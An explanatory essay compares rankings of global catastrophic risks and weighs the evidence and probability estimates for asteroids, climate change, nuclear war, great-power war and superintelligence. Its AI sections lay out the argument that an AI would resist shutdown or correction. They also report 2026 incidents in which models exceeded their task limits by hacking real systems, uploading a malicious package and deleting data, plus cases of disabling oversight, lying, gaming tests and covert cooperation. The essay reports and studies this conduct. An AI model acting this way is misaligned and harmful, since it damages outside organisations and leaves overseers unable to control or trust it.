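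The new names refer to different things. "Badly programmed superintelligence" implies that programmers write an AI's goals by hand, which stopped being a good description once developers began training neural networks on data. "Unaligned AI" covers any system whose goals differ from what people want, however it acquired them. "Loss of control" describes an outcome instead of a cause. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chaired, uses the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. That could happen without any hostile goal if governments and companies handed over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back.

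Humans could lose control of AI without an intelligence explosion. Dropping the word "singularity" therefore had an advantage, because the case for the danger no longer depended on disputed arguments about returns to research.

The change left out several ideas, including the danger of speed. If AI made research ten times as fast for a few years, new weapons might arrive much faster than governments could agree on limits, even if no AI was unaligned and people remained fully in control. Solomonoff worried about this in 1985, but neither of the newer names covers it. Nor do they cover a small group using a perfectly obedient superintelligence to seize power, which was on Bostrom's list in 2002. Enhanced humans and uploaded minds have mostly vanished from the discussion too, along with Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee what follows. The benefits have also gone, which is natural in a list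 of dangers, but Good, Vinge and Bostrom had all presented good and bad outcomes as possible results of the same event.

### Nine lists compared

Futurists had been making broader lists since the 1990s. The Millennium Project, a think tank founded in 1996, asks experts around the world to identify problems that cross borders and that no single kind of institution can solve. It phrases the resulting 15 Global Challenges as questions, such as how to achieve sustainable development while addressing climate change. In the 2017 edition, machine intelligence appears within a question about how information technology can "work for everyone". In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari gives a much shorter list of problems that no country can solve alone: nuclear war, ecological collapse and technological disruption. By disruption he means mass unemployment, surveillance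 and the manipulation of human minds and bodies far more than a machine takeover.

At Cambridge, Avin, Wintle, Rees and colleagues (2018) tried to move away from lists of causes in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*. They classify a scenario by the critical systems it would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people might fail to prevent or limit it. An asteroid impact and a nuclear war are close together in this scheme because both could block sunlight and ruin harvests.

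The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) has the most detailed institutional ranking, based on a survey of 33 risks. The United Nations published its first survey of 28 risks in July 2025, using answers from 2024, and a second in September 2026. In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the government to assess dangers that could seriously set back human civilisation. The research organisation RAND carried out that work in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which examines AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes.

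The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2026 Doomsday Clock statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, discusses AI under "disruptive technologies", a heading that also covers missile defence and the militarisation of space. The Clock does not rank these threats numerically.

| List | What qualifies | Time horizon | Compilers | AI entry | Position beside climate and conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
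| Millennium Project, 2017 | Crosses borders and needs many kinds of institution | None fixed | Expert panels in many countries | "machine intelligence", within a question on information technology | Unranked; climate is number 1, AI 6, conflict 10 |
| Harari, 2018 | No country can solve it alone | This century | One historian | Technological disruption | Unranked, with nuclear war and ecological collapse |
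| Bostrom, 2002 | Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential | None fixed | One philosopher | "Badly programmed superintelligence" | 4th of 11 bangs; nuclear war 2nd, runaway warming 11th |
| Ord, 2020 | Destroys humanity's long-term potential | 100 years | One philosopher | Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1st, well above nuclear war and climate change |
| Avin and colleagues, 2018 | Severe global catastrophe | None fixed | Six academics | None; sorts scenarios by their effects | Unranked |
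| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Harms a significant share of world GDP, population or natural resources | 2 and 10 years | About 1,300 survey respondents | "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" | Over 2 years: extreme weather 4th, armed conflict 5th, AI 30th. Over 10 years: extreme weather 1st, AI 5th, armed conflict 12th |
| Doomsday Clock, 2026 | Man-made threat to human existence | None fixed; reviewed yearly | A board of scientists and security experts | "Disruptive technologies" | Unranked, with nuclear risk and climate change |
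| United Nations, 2024 survey | Significant harm to a substantial part of humanity | To 2050 | Over 1,100 survey respondents | "Negative Outcomes of AI and Frontier Technologies" | Climate inaction 1st, large-scale war 10th, AI 17th |
| RAND, 2024 | Seriously harms or sets back civilisation worldwide | 30 years, under the Act | Researchers working for the US government | Artificial intelligence | Unranked, one of six with nuclear war and climate change |

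### What the AI entries cover

Only Bostrom's and Ord's entries are clearly about machines that escape human control. The World Economic Forum's entry covers any negative consequence of advances in AI, "intended or unintended", for people, businesses, ecosystems or economies. A respondent who fears losing a job to AI and one who fears extinction would both give it a high score. Its fifth place is therefore good evidence of widespread unease about AI, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how many respondents expect a superintelligence.

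The report does include something close to the singularity, but not in its list of risks. The World Economic Forum names four "structural forces", long-term shifts that are not risks in themselves but can affect how fast and how far risks spread. One is "technological acceleration", driven by exponential growth in computing power, which could "blur boundaries between technology and humanity" and quickly produce unpredictable new dangers. Most of that definition matches Kurzweil's ideas about the singularity. Climate change is also a structural force, so it has no entry of its own in the ranking either, though its effects, such as extreme weather, do.

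The Doomsday Clock is set by a Science and Security Board that consults sponsors including eight Nobel laureates, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The main statement for 2026, as quoted by JST, Japan's science and technology agency, lists "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" alongside nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology. The longer passage on AI covers systems that state falsehoods, help to design pathogens, influence nuclear decisions or flood the public with disinformation, but it does not mention superintelligence. The Bulletin says it chooses its subjects in the belief that "because humans created them, we can control them". That belief is reasonable for warheads and carbon emissions, but Bostrom put AI on his list because humans might not be able to control it.

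### Why the ranks differ

The largest differences between the lists come from their thresholds for inclusion. The World Economic Forum asks about damage to people and economies within ten years, while Bostrom and Ord ask whether humanity could recover. Extreme weather can do enormous damage in a decade and still leave humanity able to recover, so someone could consistently put climate change first on one list and near the bottom of the other. War's place differs for a similar reason. Ord lists nuclear war, but he treats conflict between great powers mainly as a "risk factor", something that makes several other catastrophes more likely. A survey of current dangers naturally lists war separately.

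AI climbs 25 places between the World Economic Forum's two-year and ten-year risk rankings, more than any other risk. Armed conflict falls seven places, and "geoeconomic confrontation", the use of economic weapons such as tariffs and sanctions, drops from 1st to 19th. Respondents seem to treat today's conflicts as temporary and AI as a problem for the 2030s. They answered in August and September 2025, before AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and before many forecasters moved their dates for superhuman AI to 2027 or 2028. Some of those forecasters now expect superhuman AI within the survey's two-year horizon.

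The ranks also depend on how a survey divides risks into entries. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranked 30th in the two-year outlook partly because respondents saw it as a component of more immediate risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. Misinformation was 2nd on the same list and cyber insecurity 6th, and AI contributes to both. Environmental damage, by contrast, is split into several entries, which fill half of the top ten in the ten-year outlook.

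Even the same people can rank AI very differently when the question changes. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey put AI 8th when asked to pick the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, but 30th for severity over two years. Only 4 per cent, or about 50 people, picked AI in the first question, so a small group that fears AI above everything else can be enough to place it 8th. The severity ranking averages the scores of everyone who answered, most of whom were not especially worried about the next two years.

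The first United Nations survey shows the same effect. AI ranked 17th in importance, a measure that combines likelihood and severity. But 42 per cent of respondents expected it to do serious harm between 2025 and 2031, the highest figure for any risk in that period. The International Institute for Sustainable Development headlined its summary *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*. Risks that most people thought were already happening, such as misinformation and climate inaction, could not score as high for that period. The importance scores were also close together. AI scored 31.0 and large-scale war 32.6, on a list that ran from 23.4 to 37.2, so 1.7 more points would have moved AI from 17th to 10th.

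By the second survey, of 1,300 people in 155 countries, concern about AI had risen sharply. AI ranked 24th of the 28 risks for how well prepared international institutions were, with 28th being the least prepared. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that war climbed 16 places in imminence, with 36 per cent of respondents expecting it within a year and 76 per cent within seven. The UN's news service supplied African media with an article headlined *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk*, but the United Nations still lists climate inaction as the most important risk. A Taiwanese news report, *聯合國報告：「大規模戰爭」飆升16名成全球最迫切政治風險* (吳, 2026), more precisely describes war as the only risk in the top six for importance, imminence, links to other risks and lack of preparedness.

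Recent events influence such answers. Between the two surveys, the perceived importance of biorisks and new pandemics fell more than that of any other risk, six years after Covid-19 appeared. The drop probably reflects fading memories more than any decline in the danger.

The results also depend on who is asked. Business people made up 38 per cent of the World Economic Forum's sample, and more than half of all respondents lived in Europe or North America. In the first United Nations survey, AI was among the ten most important risks in eastern and south-eastern Asia and in North Africa and western Asia, but in no other region. Researchers who specialise in existential risk are an even less representative group, because people who think such dangers are remote seldom make a career of studying them.

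The lists also draw on one another. United Nations staff found more than 100 risks by reviewing over 40 earlier risk reports, consulting institutions and testing the results, and the UN chose its 28 from these. Rees wrote one of the founding books, introduced the 2008 volume and helped to write the Cambridge classification. So AI's appearance on eight of the nine lists is much weaker evidence than eight independent judgements would be.

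## What kind of evidence stands behind each risk?

The lists borrow from one another, so a risk's place on them matters less than the evidence for it. The same four questions apply to every hazard: what people have observed, how the hazard would cause harm, how anyone can test that causal chain, and how strong the case is for extinction rather than a lesser disaster.

An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence over events. Good evidence for one of these outcomes may not be evidence for another.

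### Asteroids

Of all the hazards on the lists, the evidence is strongest for asteroids. About 66 million years ago, an object roughly 10 kilometres wide hit what is now the coast of Mexico and wiped out about three-quarters of all species. Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues inferred the impact in 1980 from a worldwide layer of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids. Geologists identified the crater, about 180 kilometres across, a decade later. Smaller impacts still happen. In 2013, an object about 20 metres wide exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with flying glass.

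Toby Ord's *The Precipice* estimates the risk from asteroids by combining the crater record, which shows how often large objects hit the Earth, with telescope surveys, which identify those that might hit next. An asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth in about one century in 6,000. Astronomers have found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids of this size, and none of those will hit in the next hundred years. Only the undiscovered 5 per cent are still a danger, so the chance of an impact in the coming century is a twentieth of 1 in 6,000, or 1 in 120,000. Comets from the outer solar system are harder to rule out because they arrive with little warning.

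People can check nearly all the evidence about asteroid impacts. In February 2025 NASA estimated that an asteroid about 60 metres wide had a 3.1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and within days further observations had reduced the chance almost to zero. NASA has also tested a way to deflect asteroids. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos, which shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour.

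The evidence is weakest on whether a large impact would cause human extinction. The impact would fill the upper atmosphere with dust and soot, darken the sky and ruin harvests. The dinosaurs died in such conditions, but humans have grain stores and fishing fleets that might keep some people alive. Craters can't show whether anyone would survive, so researchers have to rely on models of sunlight, crops and human behaviour.

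### Climate change

Thermometers show that the decade from 2011 to 2020 was about 1.1°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer. The cause is also well understood. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat that the Earth would otherwise radiate into space, and each doubling of its concentration adds roughly the same amount of warming:

ΔT = S × log₂(C/C₀)

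Here C₀ is the original concentration, C is the new one, and S is the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from one doubling of the concentration. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, puts S at about 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. The concentration has risen from about 280 parts per million to about 425, or 0.6 of a doubling. Carbon dioxide alone should therefore cause about 1.8°C of warming once the oceans have finished warming in response.

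Scientists can now check old climate forecasts against measured temperatures. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues did this for 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the measurements, and the number rose to 14 after the team corrected for differences between actual and assumed emissions. Past climates provide another test. Some recent models with high sensitivity to carbon dioxide simulate a last ice age much colder than the geological evidence indicates, which is reason to distrust their forecasts of extreme warming.

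The IPCC also rates its confidence in each finding, from very low to very high, according to how much evidence there is and how consistent it is. Where it can estimate probabilities, it uses fixed phrases, such as "likely" for at least 66 per cent and "very likely" for at least 90 per cent. For example, its 2021 report gave a likely sea-level rise of up to about a metre by 2100 under very high emissions. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres was possible, because scientists do not understand well enough how ice sheets break up.

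### The extreme end of climate change

Research is thinnest on the outcomes most relevant to extinction. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a 2000 paper about the dangers of physics experiments, noted in passing that hardly anyone had considered the cost of a small risk of catastrophic climate change. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) still called collapse or extinction caused by climate change "a dangerously underexplored topic".

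One proposed research programme would study how warming might kill on a very large scale, through famine, extreme weather, war and disease. In one of the proposal's examples, about 30 million people live in places where the average annual temperature is above 29°C. Under a scenario with high emissions and fast population growth, about 2 billion would do so by 2070, some of them in countries with nuclear weapons. There are also gaps in our understanding of the physics. *Considering catastrophe*, a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, mentions methane from thawing permafrost, the loss of forests that absorb carbon, and the disappearance of cloud cover.

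Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie objected that climate research already paid too much attention to extreme scenarios, many of which assumed implausibly high emissions. Kemp and colleagues replied that catastrophic outcomes were plausible and neglected. Each side has a point, because many studies put extreme warming into a model of crops or rainfall, but few examine what would happen if harvests, trade and governments failed together.

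Newer work has made the highest emissions look less likely. The team designing scenarios for the next round of climate models, led by Detlef van Vuuren, judged the old highest-emissions scenario implausible because renewable energy had become cheap and governments had adopted climate policies. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, though warming could go well above 3°C if the climate is highly sensitive to greenhouse gases.

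Research on tipping points is less reassuring. In 2025 one team used 34 climate models to test the Atlantic currents that warm northern Europe. The currents weakened but did not stop completely, even under extreme conditions. Another team looked at simulations that continued past 2100 and found that the currents often shut down later. Either a weakening or a shutdown would matter greatly to European farmers, but neither would come close to causing human extinction.

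There is also evidence against extinction from climate change. About 50 million years ago, the Earth was at least 10°C warmer than before industrialisation, and mammals flourished. Fossil-fuel emissions also appear unable to cause a runaway greenhouse effect like the one on Venus. However, the climate is now changing much faster, and humans depend on crops such as wheat and live in a world with nuclear-armed states. A case for extinction depends on how societies behave under extreme stress, and researchers have no equation for that like the one for carbon dioxide's warming effect.

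### Nuclear war

The direct evidence on nuclear war consists of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, which killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of that year. Governments have also carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, so physicists know what a single weapon does, but nobody has observed dozens of cities burning at once.

Near misses provide some evidence about how a nuclear war might start. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. Historians can count such episodes, but they can't tell how close each one came to war. The system was fragile if only Petrov's doubts prevented a launch, but sturdier than the story suggests if his superiors would have had the same doubts. The long absence of nuclear war doesn't show how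 likely one is, either. Even with a 1 per cent chance of war every year, 81 years would pass without one about 44 per cent of the time.

The case that nuclear war could cause a worldwide catastrophe rests on the theory of nuclear winter, which a team that included the astronomer Carl Sagan published in 1983. Soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, and blocks sunlight for years, so crops fail even far from the war. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. In their model the weapons kill about 360 million people directly and more than 5 billion starve.

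The main dispute is about how much soot would rise high enough to cause strong global cooling. A team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a burning city in 2018 and concluded that most of the soot would stay too low. Alan Robock and other supporters of the theory answered that the team had chosen an area with too little to burn. Real fires support both sides. When Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, Sagan feared that the smoke might disrupt farming across southern Asia, but it stayed low. Smoke from huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 absorbed sunlight, heated up and climbed far into the stratosphere, as the models predict. A burning city has different fuel from a forest or an oil well, so none of these fires is a full test.

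Even in Xia and colleagues' worst case, more than 2 billion people survive. Nuclear winter could be by far the worst disaster in history, but extinction would require something more, such as a collapse from which the survivors never recovered.

### War between great powers

Wars are common enough to study statistically. Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that their sizes roughly follow a power law. The probability that a war kills at least x soldiers is proportional to x^(−0.53), so wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. Under such a law, a handful of wars account for most of the deaths, and we can infer little about the next large war from decades of calm.

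Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence had fallen over the long run, and pointed to the absence of direct war between the great powers after the mid-twentieth century. Possible causes include trade, democracy and international institutions. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb replied that the data are too dominated by rare, enormous wars to show a decline. Clauset calculated that the post-war peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. Pinker may still be right about the causes of peace, but his supporters need evidence for the causes themselves.

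The power law is no guide to extinction. The Second World War killed about 16.6 million soldiers in the data Clauset used, so a war that killed everyone alive today would be about 500 times as deadly. Taken literally, the formula implies that one in every 27 wars at least as large as the Second World War would kill that many people. The formula gives this absurd result because it leaves out weapons, geography and the size of the population. The historical record is good evidence that another world war is possible, but the case that a war could cause extinction has to rest on separate evidence about nuclear or biological weapons.

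### Why a superintelligence might resist correction

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the case that one would be dangerous begins with an argument. Steve Omohundro set out an early version in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence*. It has four steps:

1. People build a system whose goals differ from what they want.
2. For almost any goal, the system can achieve more if it keeps running, keeps its goal and gains resources.
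3. A system that plans well enough will therefore try to stop people from switching it off or changing it.
4. A system that far exceeds people at planning, persuasion and technology will succeed.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the middle step of the argument with a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. The argument doesn't require hatred, consciousness or an intelligence explosion.

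The second step has some mathematical support. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in a broad class of simplified decision problems, most possible goals make it best to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. But the theorem applies to perfect planners and to most possible goals, and developers do not pick goals at random. They try to train systems that accept correction. Critics can also reject the first step by arguing that a system able to understand human wishes in detail would probably learn to follow them. Supporters answer that a system could understand a wish without caring about it. That is logically true, but it does not show what training will produce.

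Extinction would require a further step after a system took control. The system might use up resources that people need, as the Singularity Institute feared, or kill people because they could interfere with its plans. It might instead leave people alive but permanently powerless. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviews published scenarios and finds that irreversible ones appear less often than limited ones. Its two explanations are that irreversible scenarios involve too many unknowns to describe clearly and that there may be few ways to reach extinction.

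The argument is difficult to test on a small scale. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) considers the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, and lists the properties a formal model would need to help evaluate the argument for this hypothesis. For example, we can't learn about human survival from a simulated robot on a chessboard if the simulation contains no people and nothing they depend on. Each added property makes the model more complicated, so a danger of this kind could be real and still be too complex to study with current methods. This difficulty is a reason not to treat the lack of a convincing model as evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of danger.

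### What AI systems did in 2026

Since the summer, evidence has come from real computer systems as well as from arguments and laboratory tests. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, the company found a fourth case in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

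All four happened in security exercises in which the model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a target machine. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

- *Claude Mythos 5* tried to obtain a phone number so that it could register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email service, opened an account on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used stolen credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
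- *Claude Opus 4.7* attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records.
- *An internal research model* broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon the task and found no way to do so.

Anthropic first said that the models had believed they were in a simulation, but withdrew that explanation in September after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, given the same outputs one at a time without the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The internal model's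 good behaviour was partly luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no coordination between models, no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise. The company has an obvious interest in that explanation, but it published the full Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation.

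Two other incidents make the configuration mistake look less important. In the tests described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately switched on internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, and affected real people and organisations. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that OpenAI agents had been cooperating covertly before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic did not find such coordination in its own four cases.

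*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarises a United Nations panel's assessment of the Hugging Face attack. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, argues that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three were present. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not take the uncertainty as a sign of safety. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-wrote the September warning about an intelligence explosion, so the three sources are not independent.

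*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, cites the International AI Safety Report's judgement that current AI is not capable enough to cause a loss of control. It treats the experiments so far as early evidence about separate abilities. At the start of the year, that evidence came mostly from laboratories, where models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves.

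The incidents have made part of that picture out of date. Anthropic's models worked for between 10 and 34 hours in each run, and Mythos 5 got around the obstacle of a phone number. But none of them had to survive a determined attempt to shut it down, and a model would have to survive many such attempts in a real loss of control.

### A safety case that depends on weakness

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the danger is low for now. Roughly, it claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that known misalignment should do little harm, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from most of what remained. The report also lists ways this could be wrong. For instance, abilities might change suddenly as models grow, or models might recognise tests more often than the company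 thinks.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and used the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but did not remove anything.

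In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR's reasoning in the October review matters more for the singularity than its verdict. If a system is safe because it is too weak to do great harm, the case for its safety weakens with every improvement and fails for a superintelligence. Good evidence about a system's goals would hold up longer, but METR found that such evidence was missing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". There is no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, and a model that scores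 well on a safety test may only have learned to pass it. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wants evaluators to publish their evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

AI systems can behave differently when they detect a test, so a good result may mean either that the system is safe or that it detected the test. Human conflict is the only other hazard with this problem. Observing an asteroid, for example, does not change its course. Better tests can reduce the problem for AI.

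### From present systems to superintelligence

The 2026 incidents support the first step of the argument about superintelligence. Ordinary commercial training produced behaviour the developers did not want, and their tests before release failed to reveal how severe it was. Mythos 5's stated reasoning would have misled one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems, which accepted that the environment was simulated. The incidents also show that a system can do harm without a secret plan. A far more capable system with the same recklessness could be very dangerous while pursuing a task people had given it.

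These incidents don't show that AI systems have lasting goals of their own or would fight to keep them. In Anthropic's four cases the models pursued the assigned exercise, and two of them tried to stop or did stop. The incidents also don't show how such faults change as systems become more capable. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the apparent improvement may be a poor guide to how they would behave on real systems.

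Climate scientists can use a tested formula to estimate the effect of a higher carbon dioxide concentration, but AI researchers have no formula for making a prediction about superintelligence from the 80 and 30 per cent figures. The figures would not support such a prediction even if the trend had gone the other way.

### Where climate and AI differ

Critics of AI risk sometimes argue that there is data on climate change but only speculation about AI. They are largely right about the climate damage that is already under way or likely this century. Climate scientists have a measured cause, a physical mechanism and decades of forecasts that came true. The evidence on AI consists of arguments about hypothetical systems and a few months of incidents involving existing ones.

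The evidence on the dangers of climate change and AI differs much less when the danger is extinction. In both cases, people have to extrapolate far beyond anything they have observed. Measurements of 1.5°C of warming can't show how governments would behave at 6°C, and a reckless security exercise can't show what a superintelligence would do. Anyone who rejects extinction from AI purely because it is speculative should also reject extinction from climate change.

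The climate extrapolation rests on solid physics up to a given temperature, but the effects of that warming on human societies are uncertain. Extinction would require several more things to go wrong, and past warm periods are evidence against it. In the AI extrapolation, most steps after the first are untested, but if they are all correct, the expected result is a permanent loss of human control. Better evidence could therefore change the AI estimate much more than the climate estimate, in either direction.

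| Hazard | What people have observed | Link from cause to harm | How people can test it | Evidence for extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Craters, a mass extinction, the orbits of most large objects | Dust and soot block sunlight and ruin harvests | Sky surveys, orbit predictions, a deflection test | Strong for other species; depends on models for people |
| Climate change | Warming of more than 1°C and its effects | Greenhouse gases trap heat; heat damages crops, health and states | Old forecasts against later temperatures; past climates | Very weak; depends on how societies break down |
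| Nuclear war | Two bombings, many tests, several near misses | Burning cities fill the stratosphere with soot | Partly, with large fires and climate models | Weak; the best-known worst case leaves over 2 billion alive |
| Great-power war | Two centuries of data on the size of wars | Escalation between states | Statistics, though rare large wars dominate them | Almost none without nuclear or biological weapons |
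| Superintelligence | None; reckless and deceptive behaviour in weaker systems | A capable system with wrong goals resists correction | Only in part; systems may recognise tests, and the results may not carry over | An argument with untested steps |

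## How are probabilities put on these risks, and how far can they be trusted?

Published tables list probabilities for asteroid impacts and superintelligence a few rows apart, though the evidence behind them is very different. The asteroid figure is mostly an observed frequency, whereas the AI figure is a degree of belief. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent is as confident that the disaster will happen as they would be of drawing the one black ball at random from a bag of ten.

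Other probabilities come from models. A climate scientist can run a model 1,000 times with different plausible values for the climate sensitivity. If warming passes 4°C in 50 of the runs, the estimate is 5 per cent. That estimate is reliable only if the values were well chosen, and a model may leave out the step that matters most. Models of nuclear winter, for example, estimate how many people would starve after a war, but not how likely the war is.

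### From a rate to a chance per century

In *The Precipice*, Ord uses a rate of about one impact every 150 million years for asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide, the size that killed the dinosaurs. If impacts happen at random at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one in a period t is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

For a century, λt is 100 divided by 150 million, or 1 in 1.5 million. P is almost equal to λt when λt is this small, but the two differ for more common events. Something that happens once a century on average has a λt of 1 but only a 63 per cent chance of happening in any particular century. Sky surveys have ruled out an impact in the coming century by more than 99 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids of this size, which brings the chance below 1 in 150 million.

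This figure would be hard to get dangerously wrong, because even if the sky surveys were worthless, the chance would only rise back to 1 in 1.5 million.

Estimating how likely an impact is to end humanity's prospects takes judgement, because that probability can't be measured from craters. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets together at about 1 in a million over the next century. Asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres wide have a 1 in 120,000 chance of hitting Earth in that time. Even if they accounted for all of the risk, Ord would be assuming only about a one-in-eight chance that such an impact permanently destroys humanity's potential.

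### Multiplying the steps

There are no past machine takeovers to count, so some analysts divide a takeover into steps, estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiply those chances together. The best-known example is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which covers the period up to 2070. The last two columns of the table show the result if every step is 10 percentage points less or more likely (with the final step capped at 100%).

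| Step, given all the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, acts and understands its situation well enough to be dangerous | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power in a very damaging way | 65% | 55% | 75% |
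| This ends with humanity permanently losing power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| All six | 5.1% | 1.6% | 12.7% |

Few people could justify choosing 40 per cent over 30 or 50 for any of these steps, but together such changes alter the final estimate almost eightfold. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The number of steps also affects the estimate. People seldom feel sure enough of a claim about the future to put it above 90 per cent, so an analyst can lower the estimated risk just by dividing the same story into more steps. Ten steps at 90 per cent each give 35 per cent, and twenty give 12 per cent. A chain can also understate the total risk because it covers only one route to disaster. If there are three independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one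 does is 14 per cent.

The boundaries between steps can also be unclear. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament* uses a shorter chain: human-level AI arrives by 2100, it is misaligned and wants to kill everyone, and it succeeds. But some misaligned systems will be too weak to do any harm. If the second step counts only systems able to kill everyone, the third becomes certain by definition. People who agree on the total risk can therefore give different probabilities for the individual steps because they define them differently.

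### Ord's odds

The most widely quoted estimates are Ord's own judgements, published in 2020, of the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Hazard | Ord's odds |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
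| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made risks, such as a lasting dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All of these together | 1 in 6 |

Ord based his 1 in 10 figure for AI on a rough view among experts that AI has about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task this century. His figure implies about a one in five chance that such AI would lead to catastrophe. No data exist for that fraction, so it is a judgement about an argument.

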